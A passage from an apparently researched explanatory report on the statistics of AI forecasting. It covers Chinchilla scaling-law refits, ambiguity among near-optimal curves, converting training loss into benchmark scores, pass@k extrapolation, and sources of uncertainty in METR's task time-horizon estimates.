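Rounding distorted the published curve even more. The paper printed β as 0.28, but comments in its source files gave 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, that difference inflates the data term by about 13%. Restoring the missing digits removed most of the misfit, though the curve from the corrected optimisation still fitted significantly better. The revised constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, compared with about 70 for the original ones. DeepMind trained Chinchilla at the lower ratio, which the other two methods also supported.

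The last column of the table shows the fit with all 245 runs, including five outliers. Including them multiplies B by six, but β also rises, which largely cancels the change within the range of the data. At 100 billion tokens, the floor and the data term sum to 2.015 without the outliers and 2.024 with them. At 10 trillion tokens, the sums are 1.854 and 1.907, a gap six times as large. Besiroglu and colleagues report that the formula fits badly only for these five runs, which had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Dropping them is reasonable when forecasting systems trained on enough data for their size, but the standard errors in the middle column then depend on the formula holding for the remaining runs.

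### How analysts' choices move the result

Few published scaling laws have had their fits closely checked, and many could not be, because the papers don't provide enough information. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer surveyed 51 papers in *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) and found that 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 released scores or trained models. Of the papers that reported how many data points they fitted, most used fewer than 50.

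Li and colleagues then refitted the law many times, changing one decision at a time. They used the reconstructed Chinchilla data, a second published dataset, and their own systems of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted law gave an optimal ratio below 18 at budgets above 10^22 FLOP, and when they kept only runs with at least 22, it gave a ratio above 22. Removing the largest systems also shifted the optimal ratio substantially. The fit of a misspecified formula depends on which runs are included, just as the previous section's straight lines depended on which years were included.

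The result also depended on where the search started. On the reconstructed data, a search that began at Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants ended close to them, although the full grid found a curve with a lower fitting error. Using the published values as a first guess would therefore have seemed to confirm them. Changing the penalty function had less effect than most other choices, but it still produced a wide range of recommended amounts of data. Training every system with the same learning rate (the size of the steps in training), instead of tuning it for each system size, changed the fitted law greatly.

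A bootstrap interval captures none of this variation, because the bootstrap repeats the same choices on every resample. Li and colleagues decline to recommend a single procedure, because none guarantees a good fit.

### Near-optimal curves that diverge

Even a careful search returns only one curve, but very different statistical models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) studies the near-optimal set, which contains every choice of constants whose fitting error is within a given tolerance of the minimum.

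Local search can't map this set, or even show how close its own answer is to the minimum, so Mlodozeniec and Frei use a method called branch and bound. For a law with compute C as its only input, they rewrite the formula as

L = E + K × q^s, where s = log(C/C_min)

The constants A and α can be replaced by K = A/C_min^α and q = e^(−α), where C_min is the compute of the smallest run. Raising E, K or q then never lowers the predicted loss of any observed run. When each of these constants is limited to a range, the predictions for a run must therefore lie between those given by the three lowest values and the three highest. If the predictions for one run lie between 2.5 and 2.7 and its observed loss was 2.9, every curve within these ranges misses by at least 0.2. Adding up these minimum errors over all runs gives a lower limit on the fitting error of any curve within the ranges.

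The algorithm discards a box if the lower limit on its error is worse than the error of the best curve found so far. Otherwise, it cuts the box in half and repeats the check on each half. It stops when no remaining box could improve on the best curve by more than the tolerance. A variant searches for the highest and lowest predictions that near-optimal curves make at a larger scale.

Mlodozeniec and Frei demonstrate the problem by fitting E + A/C^α to ten invented runs between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP, with 2% scatter. Two curves had fitting errors certified to be within 1% of the minimum. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, they differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. A 1% tolerance is strict by statistical standards. In an ordinary least-squares fit of three constants to ten points, the usual 95% confidence region includes curves with up to about 2.9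 times the minimum squared error.

They designed that example to be ambiguous, so its factor of 74.6 doesn't indicate what to expect from typical data. They also fitted the five-constant law to four real datasets: the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, runs from Meta's Llama 3 project, a set from Apple, and an open collection called Delphi. For each dataset, they ran the usual fitting procedure from 3,125 starting points, recorded the error it reached, and then searched for the most extreme curves that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest training budget, these curves differed by factors of 14 to 146 in compute, depending on the dataset.

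Those ranges reflect both imperfect optimisation and ambiguity in the data. Branch and bound showed that the usual procedure's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the minimum, so a better search would rule out some of the extreme curves. Denser grids of starting points generally narrowed the ranges. Only more runs, or runs over a wider range of sizes, can reduce the ambiguity in the data. Mlodozeniec and Frei could not separate the two causes on real data, because certifying the range for five constants at a tight enough tolerance exceeded their computing budget. They also found their extreme curves by local search, which may have missed more extreme ones.

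A large factor in compute can also correspond to a small difference in loss. In Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, using 14 times less compute than Chinchilla, split optimally between parameters and data, raises the predicted loss from 1.97 to 2.07, and using 146 times less raises it to 2.20. A 146-fold error would make a compute budget useless, but it changes the loss by only about 12%, which is slightly too much for a forecaster who needs the loss to within 10%.

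All the near-optimal curves for a dataset have the same functional form, so their spread does not include any error in that form. In the invented example, this error is larger than the spread. The true curve was a power law with no floor, whose exponent dropped from 0.47 to 0.33 at about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP. At 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the true loss is about 0.045, but the certified band of near-optimal predictions runs from 0.120 to 0.239. Every curve in the band therefore predicts at least 2.6 times the true loss. The fitted formula cannot represent a change of exponent, so it fits the slower improvement as an approach to a floor.

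In this case, a developer could have seen that the formula was wrong by repeating a few runs to measure the scatter. The best fit missed the data by an average of about 6%, although the runs scattered around the true curve by only 2%.

### Rival functional forms

Researchers have proposed many other formulas for loss. Jared Kaplan and co-authors published an influential one in 2020, two years before Chinchilla. The main families are:

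| Form | Formula | Behaviour as scale grows |
|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | A/C^α | Loss falls towards zero |
| Power law with a floor | E + A/C^α | Loss levels off at E |
| Additive law | E + A/N^α + B/D^β | Levels off at E only if size and data both grow |
| Kaplan's law | (A/N^(α/β) + B/D)^β | No floor; the effect of size depends on the amount of data |
| Coupled law | E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ | Has a floor; γ sets how strongly size and data interact |
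| Broken power law | E + b/C^c₀ × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f) | The exponent changes from c₀ to c₀ + c₁ around C = d |

The broken power law comes from earlier work by Ethan Caballero and co-authors. The parameter f sets how gradual the change is, and each additional factor of the same kind adds another break. When c₁ is zero, the formula reduces to a power law with a floor.

In the invented runs, a pure power law fitted by least squares to ten evenly spaced points on the true curve predicts a loss of about 0.034 at 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 25% too low, but much closer than the prediction of any near-optimal curve with a floor. This result depends on the invented curve having no floor. The loss on real text has one, so a pure power law eventually predicts a loss below that of an ideal predictor. A broken power law can match both kinds of curve, but it has at least three more constants than a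 power law with a floor, and ten points would hardly determine them.

The choice of formula also affects advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data. According to Kaplan's results, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, by a factor of about 3.2. Much of this disagreement came from how the two groups trained their models and counted parameters, rather than from the formula. When Li and colleagues fitted Kaplan's formula to their data, the fit consistently implied that the best amount of training data was a single data point. They suspect that details missing from Kaplan's 2020 paper contributed to this.

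Hoffmann and colleagues recognized that their functional form was imperfect because their estimate of the best model size curved slightly as compute increased. Fits to the smaller, middle and larger runs therefore gave different projections. The team left the curvature out and noted that the best models at large compute budgets might be even smaller than they predicted.

The evidence for a richer form than the additive law comes from tests on held-out data. Caballero and colleagues extended the broken power law to several inputs, such as system size, training steps and the amount of distinct data. They fitted it to smaller runs and scored its predictions for larger ones. On Hoffmann and colleagues' loss data, the typical error was 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the additive law. The richer form also beat the additive law in all seven of the other language comparisons with two inputs, which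 included scores on downstream tasks.

Flexibility alone doesn't explain this success. With enough breaks, a simplified version of their formula can approximate any smooth relation between the inputs and the loss, but it extrapolated worse on most of the datasets. In one test on common-sense questions, its typical error was about five times that of the additive law. The full version has built-in constraints, such as a limit on performance when one input stays fixed. Caballero and colleagues also chose the number of breaks by holding out some of the larger points available for fitting, which penalises breaks that don't help with prediction.

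*Skaling* (2026) proposes a smaller change, a coupled law that adds one constant to the additive law. On a full grid of training runs, the additive law had an R-squared of 0.995 and the coupled law had 0.998, and their errors in the farthest extrapolation were about the same. On an L-shaped subset of those runs, the additive law's error was about six times as large. A poor formula can therefore add little error when the experiments cover many combinations of model size and data, but much more when they cover few.

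### The record in practice

Developers can reply that these fits work. Hoffmann and colleagues used theirs to predict that a system with Gopher's training budget should have 40 to 70 billion parameters, rather than Gopher's 280 billion. That budget was about 190 times the largest in their fixed-compute experiments. They then trained Chinchilla, which beat Gopher on nearly every task they measured. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Google's PaLM 2 team later also found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and concluded that its guidance remains valid.

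This is strong evidence that Gopher was too large, but a weaker test of the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues note that they had only two comparable runs at large scale, and even their faulty five-constant fit correctly implied a much smaller system than Gopher. The loss also changes little near the best split. On the revised fit, training at 70 tokens per parameter instead of 20 with Chinchilla's budget raises the loss by only 0.004, equivalent to wasting about 15% of the compute. Advice about the split can therefore be useful even when the constants behind it are quite inaccurate. A forecast of the loss itself needs more accurate constants, especially if someone intends to convert it into the compute needed to reach a target.

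The Delphi collection provides a more direct test. Its developers fitted a scaling law to 81 small runs, then checked its predictions against seven larger runs that used up to 300 times the compute. "Scaling laws that extrapolate 300x past the fit" reports the results. Mlodozeniec and Frei's wide ranges, including those for Delphi, are compatible with accurate extrapolation, because the usual procedure can return a curve that predicts well even when other curves have a similar fitting error.

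Developers can also keep conditions unusually stable by using the same design, data mixture and tuning rules for the small runs and the large one. If the forecast looks doubtful, they can add an intermediate run, which tests the functional form, but only up to that run's size. Caballero and colleagues simulated a noiseless scaling law with breaks and found that a fit could predict what came after a break only if some of the data lay close enough to the break.

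## Predicting task performance from training loss

Developers often forecast a model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, in two stages. They first predict training loss from compute, then use a second fitted curve to convert loss into a score. Even when the loss forecast is accurate, the predicted score can be badly wrong, because some scores change steeply with loss and others have no regular relation to it.

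The second stage commonly uses an exponential or a logistic function:

score = b + a × e^(−cL)

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k × (L − L₀)))

L is the loss, usually on text held out of training, and the other letters are constants that the developer fits separately for each benchmark. In the logistic, or S-shaped, version, b is the score from guessing and b + a is the ceiling. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and k is the steepness of the curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the logistic version assumes both that the average loss is enough to predict the score on every task and that the S-curve is the right shape.

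### A small error on a steep curve

Suppose a test has four options per question, so b is 25% and a is 75%, and let L₀ be 2.0 and k be 20. The table shows how errors in the predicted loss affect the predicted score. It uses the typical errors from the previous section, which were 0.4% for Caballero and colleagues' formula and 1.7% for the additive law.

| Predicted loss | Predicted score | Score if the loss is off by 0.4% | Score if the loss is off by 1.7% |
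|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 62.5% | 59.5% to 65.5% | 50% to 75% |
| 2.30 | 25.2% | 25.2% | 25.1% to 25.4% |

At the midpoint the slope is a × k/4, so every 0.01 of loss moves the score by about 3.75 points. A loss forecast accurate to within 1.7% therefore can't distinguish a system that answers half the questions correctly from one that answers three quarters. Errors in compute also affect the score more than the loss. The 14-fold cut in Chinchilla's compute that raised the loss only from 1.97 to 2.07 would lower the score on this invented test from 73% to 40%.

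Near chance, the score barely changes with the loss, which makes the curve hard to fit. A system with a loss of 2.3 scores 0.2 points above chance, well within the standard error of about 1.4 points for a score on 1,000 questions. A developer who has trained only systems with losses of 2.3 or more can't estimate L₀, and so can't predict when the score will start to rise.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) at Apple compared two-stage forecasts with direct ones in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They fitted both kinds to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted scores for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The direct method skips the loss and uses

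−log Q = A/C^α

where C is compute and Q is the score, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. Its average error was 2.0% of the score, and that of a direct broken power law was 2.7%. The two-stage forecasts missed by 6.4% with a logistic link and 6.7% with a linear one.

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-stage method's worse extrapolation to errors compounding across the stages. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the two-stage logistic fitted the smaller runs better than the broken power law did, yet extrapolated worse. Averaged over benchmarks, however, the two-stage fits were also worse on the runs used for fitting, with R-squared values of 0.94 and 0.97 compared with about 0.99 for the direct fits. A poor choice of link may therefore explain part of the gap. The direct formula requires a fixed mix of training data, and when the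 team trained on general web text alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance. The team reports average errors but no calibrated prediction intervals.

### How often the relation holds

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how many tasks show a simple relationship between loss and score. They reused Samir Gadre and co-authors' 2024 results on 46 tasks, which came from AI systems of various sizes trained on several collections of text. For each task, they looked at whether the score followed a straight line after they transformed the loss, for example by taking its exponential. Only 18 tasks (39%) followed the line closely. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

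The 39% figure depends on a strict definition of success. Lourie and colleagues count tasks that follow an S-curve as failures, because such curves are hard to extrapolate, and they give no numerical cut-off for a close fit. The figure is also specific to one set of experiments, but its tasks are standard, so irregular cases are easy to find.

Changes in the setup altered or reversed some of the trends. To compare systems trained on different text, researchers have to measure their loss on a common text, and the choice of that text can change the comparison. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, systems trained on the web collections C4 and RedPajama fell on the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 systems appeared much better at any given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation,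 the RedPajama systems looked better when loss was measured on C4, but measuring it on code reversed the order.

The team also compared Gadre's results with a second study, by Ian Magnusson and co-authors, on ten shared tasks. They measured the loss of 200 saved systems from that study on C4 so that both sets had the same horizontal axis. Three tasks stood out:

| Task | In Gadre's results | In Magnusson's results |
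|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Changes direction | Clean trend |
| BoolQ | Visible trend | No visible trend |
| MMLU | Rises | Rises, with a different shape and scatter |

The two studies differed in prompts, system design and, for CommonsenseQA, the number of answer options. BoolQ is a milder case because Magnusson's systems covered too narrow a range of losses to show the trend.

Other work finds a much more regular link between loss and task performance when the training data stay the same. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), systems with 14 million to 600 million parameters fell on a single curve for every task, whether they had trained on repeated text or on paraphrases of it. In *ShapleyLaw* (2026), an exponential function of loss fits six English benchmarks with R-squared values between 0.84 and 0.996. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*,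 trained systems with two designs on the same data and found that systems with equal loss had similar accuracy on several tasks. They conclude that a developer can use loss to choose between designs even when nobody can predict the capabilities, but that this correspondence fails when the data change.

The two bodies of evidence are compatible. A loss-to-score curve may work well for a single developer, who can hold the training data fixed across a set of experiments. The 2025 results are the more relevant warning for forecasters who fit a trend to systems from many developers and years, because they can't hold the training data fixed.

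### Why loss does not determine a multiple-choice score

Even with fixed data, the loss leaves out something that a multiple-choice score depends on. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the calculation in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* An AI system assigns a probability to each option, out of everything it could have written. The evaluator then computes

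share of the correct option = P(correct) / sum of P over all listed options

and marks the question right if the correct option has the largest share. The loss on the correct answer is −log P(correct), so it contains no information about how the system divides the remaining probability.

A system that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 gets the question right if three wrong options get 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them gets 0.5, and the loss is the same in both cases. The loss can even fall while the answer changes from right to wrong. Suppose a larger system raises the probability of the correct option from 0.3 to 0.4, which cuts the loss on that answer from 1.20 to 0.92. If it also raises one wrong option from 0.2 to 0.5, it now gets the question wrong.

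Using five families of AI systems and twelve benchmarks, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how strongly the score on each question correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options cut this share to about 40%, and marking answers right or wrong reduced it further. The Brier score, which gives partial credit for probability on the correct option, did not restore the correlation.

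These fluctuations may not cancel out over a whole benchmark. A shift of probability between two wrong options matters only if one of them overtakes the correct option on that question, so knowing the average probability of wrong answers does little to help predict accuracy. This explains why the relationship between loss and score can change between setups. However, the correlations describe single questions, and benchmark averages can be much smoother. Krajewski and colleagues, for example, predicted scores on several multiple-choice tests with small errors.

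Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability that a model assigns to each wrong option on each question. They found that these probabilities tend to rise with the probability of the correct answer. But for a given probability of the correct answer, the probabilities of the wrong options ranged over several orders of magnitude. They also did not test whether such forecasts would extrapolate.

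### Sudden jumps and observational scaling

On some tasks, small systems score near chance and larger ones suddenly do well. Jason Wei and co-authors called these abilities "emergent" in 2022. Schaeffer and two co-authors replied in 2023 that the scoring rule often creates the jump. For example, if an answer needs ten correct tokens in a row, raising the accuracy per token from 80% to 95% increases the share of perfect answers from 11% to 60%. More gradual scoring rules smooth some of the jumps but not all.

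Sparse data added to the confusion, because five systems spread over many orders of magnitude of compute can make a steep S-curve look like a step. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) addressed this by collecting scores from existing AI systems instead of training new ones. They used eight common benchmarks and 77 systems from 21 families, such as Llama and Qwen. Three weighted combinations of the scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between systems, and the first alone for nearly 80%.

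Their statistical model has two parts:

S = θ × log C + ν

score on a new task = σ(β × S + α)

S stands for the three capability measures, C is training compute, and σ is the logistic function. The constants θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more capability out of the same compute. The constants β and α are the same for all families, so the forecaster can pool data across families.

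Ruan and colleagues fitted the second equation to weaker systems and used it to predict how stronger ones would score on four tasks from Wei's list. The typical error was 6 to 11 percentage points, compared with 11 to 35 points when they used compute alone. They published their fitted curves in May 2024 and found that September that the curves also extrapolated well to 20 newer systems, including Llama 3.1 405B.

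This is good evidence that many apparent jumps are steep but smooth curves. However, to use the method, a forecaster needs either the future system's scores on the simpler benchmarks or its compute and its family's efficiency. Ruan and colleagues also assume that test questions have not leaked into the training data and that efficiency is constant within a family.

### Capability boundaries

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates a near-best score instead of a typical one. It uses the 98th percentile among systems with a given amount of pretraining compute (the compute for the initial training on text). Most of these systems have had further training, such as practice at following instructions, and results vary widely even among systems built on the same base model.

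To find this boundary, they fit an S-curve in the logarithm of compute, with a penalty about 49 times larger for a system above the curve than for one equally far below it (0.98 against 0.02). This pushes the curve up towards the best systems. They avoid using the single best score because it can be a fluke. One small system with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on a reasoning benchmark, while the next best system built on the same base scored 36%.

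Zhang and colleagues divided the entries on a public leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the boundary in each period, and checked it against the entries in the next.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Change between periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56.3% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Stable |
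| MUSR | Multi-step reasoning | 53.5% | Stable |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Moved somewhat, mainly at first |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard mathematics problems | 53.9% | Moved upwards |

"Stable" here means that the share of new systems at or below the old boundary stayed within two percentage points of 98%. A two-point shortfall means that 4% of new systems beat the boundary, twice the intended share. A constant that ignored compute had an average error of only 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve and 2.4 for a more flexible curve.

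The periods after the first were only three months long, so slow drift could have gone unnoticed. In a longer check, Zhang and colleagues tested about 2,400 further systems, released up to March 2026, and the old boundaries still held as upper limits except on MATH Level 5. In a separate fit by size and date, the boundary for systems with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates in the data. Part of that rise could come from training on more text, since this fit holds size constant but not compute.

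The checks between periods also cover only amounts of compute that appear in both, so they test whether the relation holds over time but not whether the S-curve extends to larger systems. A new training method could raise the boundary without extra pretraining compute. Zhang and colleagues advise refitting the boundary when too many new systems exceed it.

### Predicting success over many attempts

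A score can also depend on how many attempts a system gets. The measure pass@k is the share of problems that a system solves at least once in k attempts. If p is the chance of success on one attempt at a given problem, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@k is the average of this over all problems. Someone who can afford 50 attempts per problem may need to forecast the result of 10,000, for instance to judge how often users will get a system to produce harmful instructions.

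The answer depends heavily on how p varies between problems. In these three invented cases, the system solves 10% of problems on the first attempt:

| Distribution of p | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for every problem | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| Beta distribution with α = 1, β = 9 (moderate spread) | 10% | 92% |
| Beta distribution with α = 0.1, β = 0.9 (most near 0%, a few near 100%) | 10% | 41% |

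The usual forecast avoids this question by fitting a straight line to log pass@k against log k. *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) lists several faults in this method. The fitted points come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and their scatter varies with k. The true relation may not be a power law, or may become one only at values of k beyond the data. The extrapolated line can also predict that a system will solve more than 100% of problems.

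Kazdan and colleagues instead model the individual problems. They assume that the success rate p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1, and that the number of successes on each problem is binomial, like the number of heads in repeated coin tosses. They choose the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution. This method allows for the possibility that a problem with no observed successes is still solvable. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 50 times in a row about 61% of the time, but will almost always succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

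Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on competition programming, mathematics and a set of harmful requests, using 10,000 recorded attempts per problem as the ground truth. With a total of 10,000 attempts across all the problems in a set, their forecasts were much closer to the truth than the straight line was. An earlier method, which also used a beta distribution but sorted the estimated success rates into bins, consistently predicted too few successes at large k. They also directed more attempts to the hardest problems, and on the real data they could not separate the effect of doing so from the effect of the better statistical model.

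The beta distribution could be wrong too. It gives every problem some chance of success, so the predicted pass rate always approaches 100% as k grows. If the system can never solve some of the problems, the forecast will be too high at large enough k. A few dozen failed attempts at a problem aren't enough to tell whether the system can never solve it or would succeed on rare occasions.

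## Estimating the length of tasks AI systems can do

METR's horizon estimates depend on the assumed success curve, the choice of tasks and the recorded human times. For the strongest systems, reasonable changes to the method can change the estimated horizon by a third or more. The doubling time usually changes much less, because the longest horizon in the long-run trend is more than ten thousand times the shortest.

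### How failures on easy tasks raise the 50% horizon

The logistic curve has thin tails, so it predicts a tiny chance of failure on tasks much shorter than the horizon. Maximum likelihood fitting penalizes each failure by minus the natural logarithm of its predicted probability. The penalty is 0.69 for a failure with a predicted probability of 50% and 6.9 for one with a predicted probability of 0.1%. Because AI systems do sometimes fail at trivial tasks, the fit flattens the whole curve to reduce the penalty for those failures.

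Suppose an invented system completes two thirds of four-hour tasks. Both of these logistic curves pass through that point:

| | Steep curve | Flat curve |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted failures on one-minute tasks | 1 in 5,400 | 1 in 105 |
| 80% horizon | 2.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 50% horizon | 6.5 hours | 10.5 hours |

If the system fails about 1% of one-minute tasks, those failures flatten the fitted curve and raise the estimated 50% horizon. Results on very long tasks could correct this, but METR's suite has no tasks over 30 hours.

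Alexander Barry showed the effect on real data in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a METR research note. Barry edited Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The edited results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

Until 3 March 2026, a mistake in METR's code also flattened the curves. The code subtracted a regularisation penalty proportional to β², the square of the steepness, from the log-likelihood, which pulled the estimates of β towards zero. This raised the 50% horizons of strong systems and lowered those of weak ones, making the trend slightly too steep. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

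### Other success curves

Barry then tried eleven alternatives to the standard fit. Some changed the curve, for example by multiplying every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has a 0.5% chance of failure. Others kept the logistic curve but minimised squared error, which penalises surprising failures less, or used the same steepness for every AI system's curve. A few smoothed the observed success rates without assuming a formula. For recent systems, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

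To compare the curves, Barry left out one family of related tasks at a time, refitted each curve, and scored its predictions for the missing family. The logistic curve with a shared steepness did best. Estimating a separate steepness for each system apparently adds more noise than information. Several other curves, including METR's standard one, scored similarly to one another, so this test does little to distinguish them.

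Barry finds that reasonable modelling choices generally leave the estimates inside METR's confidence intervals. Those intervals are very wide. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. But most of the alternatives lowered the estimates of recent 50% horizons, so METR's central estimate is towards the high end of what these methods produce. A forecaster who starts from it should allow for that.

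### The choice of tasks

Barry considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, one that often makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The leading systems of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, counted only 14 tasks in that range.

METR's next suite, Time Horizon 1.1, added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. It has 228 tasks: 66 very short software actions, 157 longer software tasks, and five research-engineering problems from RE-Bench. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the update, contrasts METR's old estimate of one doubling every seven months with a much faster one. This comparison combines a change in the task suite with a change in the period measured, because the old estimate described the trend since 2019 and the new one covers systems released from 2024 onwards.

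About 15% of the tasks in the new suite are public, so an AI system could have seen them in training. Barry recalculated the horizons without them. Most 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. This was mainly because it had scored highly on RE-Bench. It succeeded in 86–100% of attempts on four of the five RE-Bench problems, compared with 0–50% for Claude Opus 4.5.

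Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate. The system seems unusually good at optimisation problems, which make up RE-Bench. If so, the 40% drop shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon near the limit of the suite.

### Errors in the human times

METR estimates how long each task takes humans by using the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times or, for 29% of tasks, an expert's estimate. Barry calculates that 80% of single attempts are within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. The estimates can reverse the order of difficulty. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task that METR's data lists at 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard version.

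These errors don't simply cancel out. The longest times in a noisy list tend to be overestimates, so the strongest systems appear to have completed longer tasks than they did. Noise also groups tasks of different true lengths under the same recorded length, which flattens the curve and lowers the 80% horizon.

Barry tried two corrections. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. The other, known as SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), adds more noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon responds, and extrapolates back to zero noise. Barry fitted

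horizon with added noise = observed horizon × e^(bλ)

where λ is the amount of added noise relative to the amount already there. Setting λ to −1 estimates the horizon without noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, doubling the noise raised the horizon by a factor of about 1.6 on average, so removing it divides the horizon by the same factor.

| Curve fitted to Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | After the noise correction |
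|---|---|---|
| Logistic, METR's standard | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Logistic with a 0.5% minimum failure rate | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Weibull survival curve | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours |
| Logistic with shared steepness | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours |

The correction brings the four curves much closer together, which suggests that they disagreed partly because they respond differently to noise. But the correction is itself an extrapolation, and Barry can't rule out any true reduction between 0% and 60%. Either applying the correction or using only private tasks, alone, leaves the estimates well inside the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Doing both gives 5.2 to 5.6 hours across the four curves, around the interval's lower bound.

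### Which tasks an 80% horizon describes

METR calculates the 50% and 80% horizons from the same two constants, h and β, so they are not independent measurements. With natural logarithms, the 80% horizon is

h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR's January 2026 note points out that better results on long, difficult tasks can lower the 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the curve.

80% success can also be defined in more than one way, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Moss (2026) distinguishes two horizons in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. The typical horizon is the task length at which a system has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of succeeding at a randomly drawn task of that length.

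Suppose that half of all tasks are as hard for AI systems as tasks eight times longer, and the other half are as easy as tasks eight times shorter. A system has a 50% horizon of eight hours, and its odds of success halve whenever the difficulty rises by a factor of e^0.69, about 2. (That corresponds to β = 0.69 per doubling.)

At two hours, the AI system then completes 80% of tasks of average difficulty, 97% of easy tasks and 33% of hard ones, or 65% overall. The length at which it completes 80% of randomly chosen tasks is 38 minutes. The two definitions of task length agree at a 50% success rate, where the easy and hard tasks balance.

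Moss estimated the spread of difficulty from METR's data and got a typical 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR had reported about 15 minutes. Moss first described METR's figure as a typical horizon that overstated practical ability roughly tenfold. In the comments, METR's Thomas Kwa replied that the logistic fit includes every attempt at every task of a given length, so the spread of difficulty already flattens the curve and the result is closer to the marginal definition. Moss accepted that "typical" was wrong but doubted that METR's figure matches either definition.

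A statistician who works with METR also took the marginal approach and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems. The result probably differs from Moss's partly because Moss pooled tasks with measured times and tasks with guessed times, and so treated errors in the guesses as real differences in difficulty. The tenfold overstatement is therefore doubtful, but the right 80% figure remains unsettled.

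With a straight-line trend, switching to the marginal definition also moves Moss's forecast for a one-month 80% horizon from February 2029 to October 2030.

### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

If METR's recorded times were all too short by the same factor, every horizon would be too short by that factor. This would shift the trend line by a constant on a logarithmic scale and leave the doubling time unchanged.

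ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of the human task times changed the doubling time by less than 10% but found much larger shifts in the horizons themselves. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, that would move a forecast date by about five months.

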